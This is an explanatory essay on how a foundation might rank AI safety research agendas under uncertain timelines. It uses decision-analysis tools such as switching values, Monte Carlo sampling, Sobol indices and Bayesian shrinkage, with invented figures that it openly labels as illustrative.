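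MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people who want to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk should aim at around 2045, the opposite of the advice for takeover-risk researchers. They reason that AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, and that this other work matters only if humanity avoids takeover. However, today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, which a later kind of AI might not do. In that case, longer timelines could carry more takeover risk than the note assumes.

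### Ord's case for slower projects

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, argues that AI safety researchers underrate projects that need five years or more. On his forecast, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value, like the book in his example. It is therefore better than a project with immediate results if, before this discount, it is worth more than 1.25 times as much (1/0.8). For someone who sees a 50% chance of arrival within five years, it has to be worth more than twice as much.

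Ord thinks advantages of this size are common, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, so the organisation has achieved far more than Ord could have done alone. His other example is AI governance, a field that barely existed ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples show how much a project can grow when it has time, but Ord picked these successes in hindsight, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail.

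Longer timelines also change which projects make sense. By 2035, the leading companies and AI techniques may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. Ord recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world. For the foundation, this counts against monitoring software that works only with current agents, even if its short-term results are excellent.

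Ord still recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability warrants. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, while people who already work on AI safety may hedge too much. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected people to neglect early scenarios, because it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a danger that will probably seem imaginary afterwards. Ord may be right that opinion in the field has since moved far enough to reverse the problem, but he says nobody knows how effort is divided overall.

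### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Ord about broad distributions but argues in a reply that most people should still focus on short timelines. He considers such work more neglected and easier to target, because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He also thinks short timelines are riskier and most safety work has more leverage in riskier worlds. His probabilities also support this focus, since he gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

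Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and he sees less benefit in the other direction. Suppose that the short scenario has a probability of 0.2 and that long-timeline work is worth 1 unit in the long scenario and nothing in the short one. If short-timeline work is worth a fraction *a* of a unit in the long scenario, it wins when its leverage in the short scenario exceeds:

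4 × (1 − a)

With no transfer, short-timeline work still requires the original 4 units. If it is half as useful as long-timeline work when AI comes late, it requires only 2.

Projects differ in how well their results transfer to later systems. Experience monitoring agents could help researchers monitor later systems, but a tool built for one company's current software may be obsolete within a few years. Acting on short timelines could also do harm if AI comes late. Another commenter objected that AI companies justify pushing the technology forward by saying that powerful AI may come soon anyway and that they should be the ones to make it safe.

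#### A worked example with leverage weights

In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) bases a calculation on Greenblatt's arguments. The post recommends estimating when people will make the decisions that most shape how AI turns out, some of which may come well before or after any milestone in AI capabilities. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for the timing of these decisions, and tlevin multiplied it by assumed leverage and rescaled the results to 100%.

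| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies these figures to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the leverage weights, they would give up the 15% of decisions made before 2029 and gain 18% (40% of the 45% made from 2029 through 2036), so the degree is slightly better than starting work. With the weights, they would give up 44% to gain about 17%.

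The degree loses its advantage once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times that of the next eight years (18 divided by 15). The decision therefore doesn't depend on the multiplier of 3 being exactly right, which matters because tlevin took the multipliers from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be completely wrong.

The same weighting weakens Ord's calculation. If the 20% of cases in which AI arrives within five years have three times the leverage of the remaining cases, they contain 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, of the available value. A five-year project that misses them keeps 57% of its value rather than 80%. To match an immediate project, it would have to be worth about 1.75 times as much when it finishes in time.

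### Delaney's list of considerations

The considerations that Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists all concern leverage:

| Consideration | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | Short | Fewer people will have had the chance to help |
| Predictability | Short | The companies, techniques and politics are easier to foresee |
| Firefighting | Short | If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk may come from unusually early AI |
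| Option value | Short | Someone who prepared for early AI can change plans if it comes late |
| Career capital | Long | Many people in the field are young and will gain influence |
| Work that has to happen in sequence | Long | Some agreements and movements take many years to build |
| Political opportunity | Long | A later US government may be more open to regulation |
| Playing to your outs | Long | If catastrophe is very likely, most of the hope may lie in late arrival |
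| Flourishing futures | Long | More time to prepare may make the best futures easier to reach |

Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests that people plan for roughly the 30th percentile of their distribution, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In theory, he adds, people should weigh their impact across all timelines. He also thinks people should specialise even if they agree on the probabilities. Staff at leading AI companies are better placed to act on very short timelines, while high-school students should plan more for long ones.

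#### How likely catastrophe is

Firefighting and playing to your outs lead to opposite conclusions because they assume different levels of risk. Delaney connects playing to your outs with a logistic success curve, on which the chance of a good outcome follows an S shape as effort increases. If that chance is p, the slope of the curve is proportional to p × (1 − p), so extra effort helps most when p is 0.5.

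Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a good outcome at 10% on short timelines and 50% on long ones. The slopes are 0.09 and 0.25, so extra effort achieves about 2.8 times as much on long timelines. An optimist who puts the chances at 50% and 90% gets the same slopes in reverse and should favour short timelines by the same factor, although both agree that short timelines are more dangerous. On this model, Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore holds only while the chance of a good outcome stays at or above about one half. Below that, extra risk makes effort less effective.

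#### Changing plans later

Option value is easiest to see with a fixed workforce. Suppose 100 researchers think AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 20 years. If it hasn't arrived after 10 years, all of them can spend the next decade preparing for the later date. Putting equal work into both dates would therefore require all of them to spend the first decade preparing for the early one.

This reasoning fails for work that needs more than ten years of sequential steps, because nobody who started it in the second decade could finish in time. The reasoning also assumes that researchers can change fields easily. A theorist who has spent ten years testing monitors may have lost touch with the theory, and there may be no younger theorists to take over.

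AI companies have a particular reason to prepare early because they could end up controlling very powerful systems at short notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including very capable AGI before the end of this decade. It concludes that frontier developers need an "anytime" approach they can put in place if timelines prove short.

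Some of these arguments predate the current AI boom. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) asked readers what, apart from probability, should make people favour short or long timelines. One answer suggested that very long timelines could be neglected too, because a long period without progress might discredit AI safety and drive people away. Medium timelines would then be the least neglected. The same answer noted that a war or another disaster could end people's ability to influence AI before it arrives, which is a reason to discount work aimed at late dates.

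### Separating probability from leverage

Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree mainly about probability, though part of the gap comes from their different milestones. MacAskill and Taylor's note leaves probability aside, so anyone who disputes its conclusions is disputing leverage. Ord and Greenblatt differ on both. Ord gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and Greenblatt gives it 50%, which makes their odds 0.25 and 1. Multiplying these by possible leverage ratios gives the value of short-timeline work relative to long-timeline work, ignoring any transfer between the two:

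| Leverage, short ÷ long | Ord's odds | Greenblatt's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5 |

If Greenblatt and Ord agreed on a leverage ratio of 3, their forecasts would still lead them to different choices. At a ratio of 5, both would favour short-timeline work, so they would not need to agree on a forecast to make the choice. The table makes their disagreement about probability look larger than it is, because Greenblatt is forecasting the automation of AI research while Ord is forecasting transformative AI, which may come later.

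If AI research suddenly accelerated, short timelines would become more likely, but the foundation still wouldn't know whether a monitoring grant achieves more on a short timeline than a theory grant does on a long one. To judge this leverage, it would need evidence about how quickly grantees can hire, how much other funders will spend before each date and whether AI companies would adopt the results. It could ask its advisers to estimate probabilities and leverage separately, then recalculate each adviser's ranking using another adviser's probabilities. If the rankings still differ, more research on timelines won't resolve the disagreement.

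## Testing which assumptions decide the ranking

Under the balanced forecast of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, alignment theory leads with 3.2 units, ahead of interpretability at 2.8 and monitoring at 2.3. The foundation needs to know how wrong its inputs would have to be to change that order. Sensitivity analysis involves varying an estimate's inputs to see which ones change its conclusion. Published comparisons suggest that the ranking may be fragile, since Cotton-Barratt's result could reverse if a different respondent were asked, and Forethought's could reverse if the estimates were made on a different day. The tests below start with hand arithmetic and then use simulation. All figures for the three agendas are still invented.

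### Changing one input at a time

The quickest test is to change one input, hold the others fixed and find the switching point, the value at which two agendas swap ranks. The method is standard in government. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, covers "switching values" in its chapter on comparing a shortlist of options.

Suppose the foundation doubts its probability for the short scenario. Call that probability p, and let the medium and long scenarios share the rest in their present ratio of 4 to 3. The expected values are then:

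monitoring = 4p + (11/7) × (1 − p)

alignment theory = (32/7) × (1 − p)

Theory and monitoring are equal when 4p = 3 × (1 − p), which gives p = 3/7, or about 43%. Monitoring leads above that value. Interpretability never leads, because monitoring overtakes it at 40%, when theory is still ahead of both.

The switching points depend on which scenario loses probability as the short scenario gains it. If only the long scenario loses probability, interpretability moves into first place when the short scenario reaches about 37%, and monitoring replaces it at 40%. If only the medium scenario loses probability, theory stays first until the short scenario reaches 52.5%. A switching point therefore means little unless the scorer states which other probabilities fall.

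The scores in the table have switching points too.

| Score | Present value | Switching point | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, long scenario | 8 | 6.7 | Interpretability |
| Interpretability, medium scenario | 4 | 5 | Interpretability |
| Interpretability, long scenario | 3 | 4.3 | Interpretability |
| Theory, medium scenario | 2 | 1 | Interpretability |
| Monitoring, short scenario | 4 | 7 | Monitoring |

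Theory's long-scenario score has the least room for error, since theory would lose the lead if that score fell by 17%. The score assumed a 40% chance that AI companies would adopt the theory. If the chance were below one in three, interpretability would lead. Nobody can estimate that chance to within seven percentage points, because the theory doesn't exist yet.

The scorer should compare each switching point with the input's plausible range. Monitoring's short-scenario score would have to rise by 75%, from 4 to 7, to reach its switching point. If the scorer knows that score only to within a factor of three, it could be as high as 12, so 7 is well inside the plausible range.

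### Changing inputs together

Two small scoring errors can together change the ranking even if neither does alone, so testing each score separately can miss the change. If theory's long-scenario score is 7 instead of 8, theory still leads, with 2.9 units. If interpretability's medium-scenario score is 4.5 instead of 4, theory still leads, by 3.2 to 3.0. With both changes, interpretability leads by 3.0 to 2.9.

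Such misses become more likely as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric argument for this, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) explain with a cube in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. Each dimension is one input, and the best guesses lie at the centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are wrong together. Every point tested lies inside a sphere that just touches the faces. The sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. The foundation's table has eleven inputs (nine scores and two probabilities, which determine the third probability). Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers across 19 subject areas and found that 42% did not properly explore the space of their inputs.

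Monte Carlo sampling changes all the inputs at once:

1. Give each input a range and decide how likely the values within it are.
2. Draw one value for every input at random.
3. Calculate the three expected values and note which agenda leads.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each agenda comes first.

The foundation should report that count instead of a separate range for each agenda. Its decision depends on the order of the agendas, and separate ranges don't show whether two scores tend to rise and fall together. The count also needs fairly few draws. If theory comes first 64% of the time, 10,000 draws will usually estimate that figure to within one percentage point. Because the count doesn't show how far apart the scores are, the foundation should also record how many units it would lose, on average, by choosing each agenda.

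To measure how secure the ranking is, each draw must include a probability for every scenario and produce an expected value for every grant. An easy mistake is to draw a single scenario instead, which measures how often each grant would turn out best in hindsight. Interpretability would then come first in 40% of draws, since it has the highest score in the medium scenario, while monitoring and theory would each come first in 30%. Theory would still have the highest expected value because of its large lead in the long scenario.

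### Errors that two agendas share

Suppose theory's 3.2 and monitoring's 2.3 are the medians of lognormal estimates, meaning the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Each estimate is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, theory's range is about 1.1 to 9.6 and monitoring's is about 0.8 to 6.9. The ranges overlap so much that the comparison looks almost worthless.

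How often theory wins depends on the correlation between the errors, written ρ. The standard deviation of each logarithm is ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.668, and the gap between the two medians is ln(3.2 / 2.3), or about 0.330. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, then:

chance that theory beats monitoring = Φ(0.330 / (0.668 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))))

| Correlation of the log errors | Chance that theory beats monitoring |
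|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61% |
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 78% |
| 1 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.8, theory's chance of winning rises from 64% to 78%, even though each estimate is as uncertain as before. A shared error multiplies both scores by the same factor, so it cancels when the scorer compares them. If the foundation has put the overall risk of catastrophe at twice its true level, both scores are double what they should be, but the true values of 1.6 and 1.15 have the same order and ratio. After the shared part cancels, each estimate has an independent error of only about a factor of 1.6.

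Errors about timelines, by contrast, push the two scores in opposite directions. If transformative AI comes later than the foundation expects, the foundation has undervalued theory and overvalued monitoring. Because these errors are negatively correlated, the comparison is less reliable than it would be if they were independent. A scorer can therefore skip much of the debate over how likely catastrophe is or how much the future is worth, provided that these affect every agenda by the same proportion, and spend the time on timelines, adoption and each agenda's own chance of success.

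### Finding the inputs responsible

A Monte Carlo count measures how insecure a lead is but does not identify the inputs that make it so. Variance-based indices, often called Sobol indices, fill this gap. Variance is the average squared distance of a result from its mean. An input's first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone could fix that input:

first-order index = Var(E[result | input]) / Var(result)

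Suppose a theory grant is worth 4 units if the research succeeds and developers adopt it, and nothing otherwise. Success and adoption each have a 50% chance and are independent, so the grant's value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. Learning whether the research succeeded changes the expected value to either 2 or 0, and those two values have a variance of 1. The index for success is therefore 1/3, and so is the index for adoption. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, since neither is worth anything without the other. An input's total index also includes all of its interactions, so here it is 2/3 for each input.

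In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) tested sensitivity indices on a product of eight factors. Two could vary between 0 and 2, and the other six only between 0.75 and 1.25. The first-order index was 0.329 for each of the first two and 0.021 for each of the other six. The interaction between the first two added 0.110. Expected-value estimates for research agendas are also built from products, so they are likely to contain similar interactions.

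Sobol′ calculates the indices by running the model three times in each trial. He draws two complete sets of inputs and runs the model on the first. In the second run, he keeps the input of interest and takes all the others from the second set. If the two results stay close over many trials, that input largely determines them. In the third run, he starts from the first set again and replaces only the input of interest. The size of the resulting change gives that input's total index. The method uses only the model's results, so it works on a spreadsheet that can't be analysed with algebra.

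The gap between two agendas' scores is the most useful result for the foundation, because an uncertain value for the future could account for most of the variance in each score without ever changing which agenda leads. The following table covers the gap between theory and monitoring, with each input spread evenly over its range and the medium and long scenarios again in a ratio of 4 to 3.

| Input | Range | Share of the variance | Share if theory's range is only 6 to 10 |
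|---|---|---|---|
| Theory's long-scenario score | 2 to 14 | 52% | 11% |
| Probability of the short scenario | 0.1 to 0.5 | 32% | 60% |
| Monitoring's short-scenario score | 1 to 7 | 13% | 25% |
| Interactions | | 3% | 4% |

With the wide range, the foundation would learn most from asking what a finished theory could achieve, but with the narrow one it would learn most from better forecasts. Narrowing a single range changed the advice, so a biased choice of ranges can distort it as much as a biased score. The definition of the indices also requires independent inputs, as Saltelli and colleagues note, so the indices will be misleading if the research succeeds mainly in worlds where it matters least.

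### Describing the cases in which a choice fails

Every method so far except the search for switching points requires the scorer to decide how likely each value is. Under deep uncertainty, informed people may disagree about these probabilities. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts with a proposed choice and looks for the conditions in which it does badly. One of its tools, scenario discovery, analyzes a large set of simulated cases to find a short description of those in which the choice fails.

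The analyst first runs the model on combinations of inputs spread evenly across their ranges. The even spread is a way to search the ranges and does not imply that the combinations are equally likely. The analyst then labels each case by whether the choice failed. Finally, the analyst uses an algorithm, usually the patient rule induction method (PRIM), to find a "box", a set of limits on one or more inputs that contains many failures and few successes. A box has high coverage if it contains most of the failures, and high density if most of the cases inside it are failures. A box that limits fewer inputs is easier to understand.

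Suppose the foundation plans to fund theory and counts a case as a failure if another agenda ranks first. The foundation varies the probability of the short scenario from 0.1 to 0.5 and theory's long-scenario score from 2 to 14. Theory fails in 42% of the cases. A single condition, a long-scenario score below 7, covers 91% of these failures, and theory fails in 92% of the cases that meet it.

The foundation can now ask its advisers whether the chance of adoption is below 35%, which is what a score below 7 means if the other factors are unchanged. They don't have to agree on a forecast to answer. An adviser who thinks adoption is that unlikely should oppose the theory grant on almost any timeline within the range. The description misses about 9% of the failures, mostly cases in which the short scenario is likely and monitoring wins even though theory's score is above 7.

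RAND researchers made a similar comparison of climate policies before they had algorithms for finding the boxes. They ran four policies through 1,611 simulated futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. A carbon tax alone did best where climate damage was low and new technology faced few obstacles to spreading. In the other futures, a tax combined with technology subsidies did best. The researchers then had a computer search the inputs they had not examined for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none. A foundation could easily copy that last step by asking a critic to find plausible inputs that overturn its ranking. If the critic succeeds, the foundation needs a separate decision rule to choose among the agendas.

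### What better information would be worth

If the foundation could learn the true scenario before making the grant, it would fund monitoring in the short scenario, interpretability in the medium one and theory in the long one:

0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 units

Without that knowledge, the foundation's best choice is theory at 3.2 units, so perfect information would be worth 2.0 units. If scores rise in proportion to spending, the foundation could spend about $3.8 million of its $10 million to learn which scenario is true and still do as well as it would without knowing. All of the gain comes from the short and medium scenarios, because in the long scenario the foundation would fund theory anyway.

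Real forecasts are worth much less. Suppose a forecasting project names the true scenario 70% of the time and each of the other two 15%. If the foundation funds whichever agenda looks best after each forecast, its expected score is about 4.1 units, a gain of 0.9. If the project is right only half the time and its errors are evenly split, the gain falls below 0.2.

Certainty about timelines may also come too late to use. If the foundation waits until 2030, it will know whether transformative AI arrived in the short scenario. If it did, the money can no longer prevent anything. If it did not, the remaining probabilities are 4/7 for the medium scenario and 3/7 for the long one, and theory is worth about 4.6 units. The chance of reaching that point is 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4.6, or 3.2 units, the same as theory is worth today. Waiting therefore gains nothing even if the delay does not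 harm the research, and it loses value if the delay does. Waiting until 2040 to tell the medium scenario from the long one would leave at most 2.4 units.

Other information is worth less but is available in time. Suppose theory's long-scenario score is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and a review by theorists and AI company engineers could settle which. If the score is 4, theory's value falls to 2.0 and the foundation funds interpretability instead, which is worth 2.8. If it is 12, the foundation funds theory, which is worth 4.4. The average is 3.6 units, a gain of 0.4 over funding theory without the review. That is a fifth of the value of knowing the true scenario, but the foundation could commission the review this month.

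### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk and must decide how fast to spend it. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, and the funder tries to maximise that chance, averaged over possible arrival dates.

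These were the best average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital spent each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Cook and Corlouer give the last figure as 6.5% elsewhere. The table shows an interaction that one-at-a-time tests miss. A scorer who varied only the difficulty would conclude that harder problems call for faster spending if they started from a 2030 median, but slower spending if they started from 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains much of this difference, since a funder with little money and a distant deadline may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

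The best rate varies sevenfold, but using the wrong rate sometimes makes little difference. Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with spending a constant 4% a year. The best schedule did at least 39% better with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but under 2% better with a hard problem and a 2050 median. A funder who mainly expects the second case has little reason to pay for a more precise estimate of the best rate.

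Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at once. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best schedule with one change was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. He warns that these results came from few samples. They still support the model's main practical conclusion, that funders should have been spending more than the 3% a year, at most, that they were spending at the time. They give much less support to any particular rate, and none to 35%.

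In one version of their model, Cook and Corlouer include a "fire alarm" that warns the funder that AGI is near. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, the model's measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. These gains appear even though Cook and Corlouer assume that money buys little extra research by then. Doubling research spending makes research grow 23% faster in normal times, but only about 3.5% faster after the alarm. Under these assumptions, they unexpectedly found that the prospect of an alarm is a reason to spend more beforehand rather than hold money back for it.

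Many of the inputs are guesses by Cook, who says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes only that long. The model also handles outsiders' research poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider its greatest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The funder's schedule matters little if others would solve the problem anyway.

The exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication, which tested two of the inputs. Cook and Corlouer had set the starting capital at $4 billion, assuming that about 15% of the community's $32.3 billion would go to AI risk. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion, which is well within their 90% range of $1 billion to $15 billion. Their 20% growth rate also depended on his fortune. Without it, past growth was only 6 or 7% a year,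 close to the bottom of their range of 5 to 40%. The same bankruptcy lowered both values, but a simulation that drew capital and growth independently would seldom have produced two such low values together.

### What the tests leave out

Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, shows the limits of testing assumptions on a larger scale. Users enter a distribution for each uncertain input instead of a single number. Each simulation also randomly varies whether critical events go well, so a project may achieve its full value, achieve nothing or do harm. This gives users a realistic picture of how often a project would be wasted. Rethink Priorities still calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

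One reason to test the assumptions is that someone has to choose the distributions. Rethink Priorities warns that where people are truly ignorant, a distribution can create false confidence that the model has captured their ignorance, when they have replaced it with a somewhat arbitrary shape. The ends of the ranges matter most, because results too rare and extreme to fit on the model's charts could still account for a large part of a project's expected value, even for less speculative projects.

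The foundation's table could have the same problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that theory's long-scenario score is 500 instead of 8. Theory's expected value under the balanced forecast would rise from 3.2 to about 4.7 units, though 99 draws in 100 would be unchanged. Whether theory had a large lead would then depend on whether the scorer had allowed for such a rare value. Reporting how often each agenda comes first partly guards against this, because one extreme draw counts no more than any other. But the count would also not reflect a real chance of an enormous benefit.

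Sampling also can't reveal what the model omits. Rethink Priorities notes that its existential-risk module covers only projects that reduce near-term extinction risk, and leaves out work such as improving how institutions make decisions. It adds that a model missing an important input will produce too narrow a range of results, however many simulations someone runs. Saltelli and colleagues make the same point about any assumption the analyst holds fixed.

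Before the foundation added a term for harm to its formula, even a million draws could not have produced a negative score for any agenda, and monitoring would have looked safe in every draw. The foundation found the missing term by reading critics of safety research. A second adviser who builds an estimate from scratch, without seeing the first adviser's formula, is more likely to find the next omission than the foundation would be by running another million draws.

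## Correcting the highest scores for estimation error

Even if the foundation's formula leaves nothing out and its scorers are as likely to rate an agenda too low as too high, the highest score is probably too high, because an agenda often comes first partly through errors in its favour. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option can fall well short of its estimated value.

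### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose three agendas are each truly worth 2 units, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each score is right on average, but the foundation funds the agenda with the highest score, and the highest of the three scores averages 2.85. On average, the foundation therefore expects 2.85 units and gets 2. This gap grows with the number of agendas, from 0.85 units with three to about 1.5 with ten and 2.4 with 76, the number ranked in the 2025 expert survey. It is also proportional to the standard deviation of the errors.

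The problem is smaller when some options really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
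| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. The lower figure matches the difference between the winning score and the value of the truly best option. That difference leaves out the loss from sometimes picking the wrong option.

Among equally valuable agendas, the one with the largest estimation errors is also the most likely to score highest. Suppose the three agendas are still worth 2 units each, but the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 for monitoring, 1 for interpretability and 2 for alignment theory. Theory then comes first 42% of the time and monitoring only 27%. When theory comes first, its score is about 1.8 units too high on average. Theory also comes last 42% of the time, but a funder who considers only the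 top-scoring agenda doesn't fund it in those cases.

### Shrinking each score towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The scorer starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the value of an agenda before anyone has estimated it. The corrected score lies between the prior's mean and the estimate, and it is closer to the estimate when the estimate is more reliable. If the prior and the errors are both normal (bell-shaped), the formula is:

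corrected score = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the foundation's prior has a mean of 2 units and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the sizes given above. For theory, w is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so its corrected score is 2 + 0.2 × (3.2 − 2) = 2.24. These are the results for all three agendas under the balanced forecast, with invented figures throughout:

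| Agenda | Estimate | Error standard deviation | w | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| Interpretability | 2.8 | 1 | 0.5 | **2.40** |
| Alignment theory | 3.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.24 |

After the correction, theory, the most speculative of the three, loses its lead and ties with monitoring, even though its original score was unbiased. Interpretability now leads slightly. On these assumptions, the chance that it is truly better is only 56% against theory and 58% against monitoring.

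The order changed because the errors differ in size. If all three had a standard deviation of 1, every w would be 0.5 and theory would still lead, with 2.6 units. A funder with equally reliable scores can therefore choose the winner without the correction, but needs it to predict what the winner will achieve. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result from simulated experiments that compare several treatments. Uncorrected averages were best for picking the treatment, but usually needed correcting to predict its performance, unless the treatments differed a lot. The paper's basic model gives every treatment the same variance, so the result doesn't justify using raw scores when one agenda is far more speculative than another.

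The correction works well if the prior is right. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) studied the problem for online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. In the 2026 version of the paper, they simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant results. The raw estimates in this group were too high, while estimates shrunk towards the correct prior were right on average. They knew the correct prior because they had generated the true effects from it. They warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so after selection.

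### The dispute over taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader case for skepticism in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a rough estimate needs adjusting for what people already know about how much good an action usually does, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. He was responding to donors who ranked charities by explicit formulas, even when many of the inputs were guesses.

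He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking by average puts the first restaurant ahead, though most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's rating. The restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70 by the same rule.

Karnofsky applied a formula equivalent to the one above to charities. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had worked it out for him. Karnofsky also applied it to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm unless the victim hands over money. Suppose the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1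 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100. A larger claim therefore counts for less if its error grows in proportion. A fixed discount doesn't have this effect, because a claim multiplied by 0.0001 can still outweigh the alternatives if X is large enough.

Karnofsky also worried that if donors reward high estimates regardless of the evidence, a charity can gain by disclosing little about its results. He thought donors could rarely put reasonable numbers on the prior and the error, so he preferred openly stated intuitions to a rough formula. In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but pointed out that this is a way of calculating expected value correctly, not a reason to stop maximising it.

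#### Who chooses the prior?

Setting a prior requires a reference class (a group of similar cases), and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. Karnofsky noted that a deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. He believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a stronger prior, and that weakening it had moved lesser-known beers above mainstream ones in the rankings.

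The foundation's ranking is just as sensitive to the prior mean. With the prior's standard deviation fixed at 1, monitoring leads if the mean is below about 1.5 units, interpretability if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and theory if it is above 2.5. The ranking is less sensitive to the standard deviation. With the mean fixed at 2, interpretability leads for any standard deviation between about 0.45 and 2.2.

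These results show why a prior needs a justification. But taking a score literally also amounts to choosing a prior, an extremely wide one under which an agenda worth 1,000 units is about as plausible as one worth 2. Few people who have watched research projects succeed and fail would accept that assumption.

#### Heavy tails

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects to Karnofsky's use of a normal prior. His charts show an estimate ten standard deviations above the prior mean. A normal prior treats a value that high as roughly five billion trillion times less likely than an average one, so it nearly rules out an extraordinary project in advance. The paper argues that nobody has grounds for such confidence. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme values more probability, so it shrinks high estimates much less.

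Suppose there is a 95% chance that an agenda comes from the foundation's original prior, and a 5% chance that it comes from a group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. With theory's error still at 2, the corrected scores are:

| Theory's estimate | Normal prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The heavier tail hardly affects the foundation's present scores, and interpretability still ranks first. It would greatly affect a proposal with a claimed score of 12 units.

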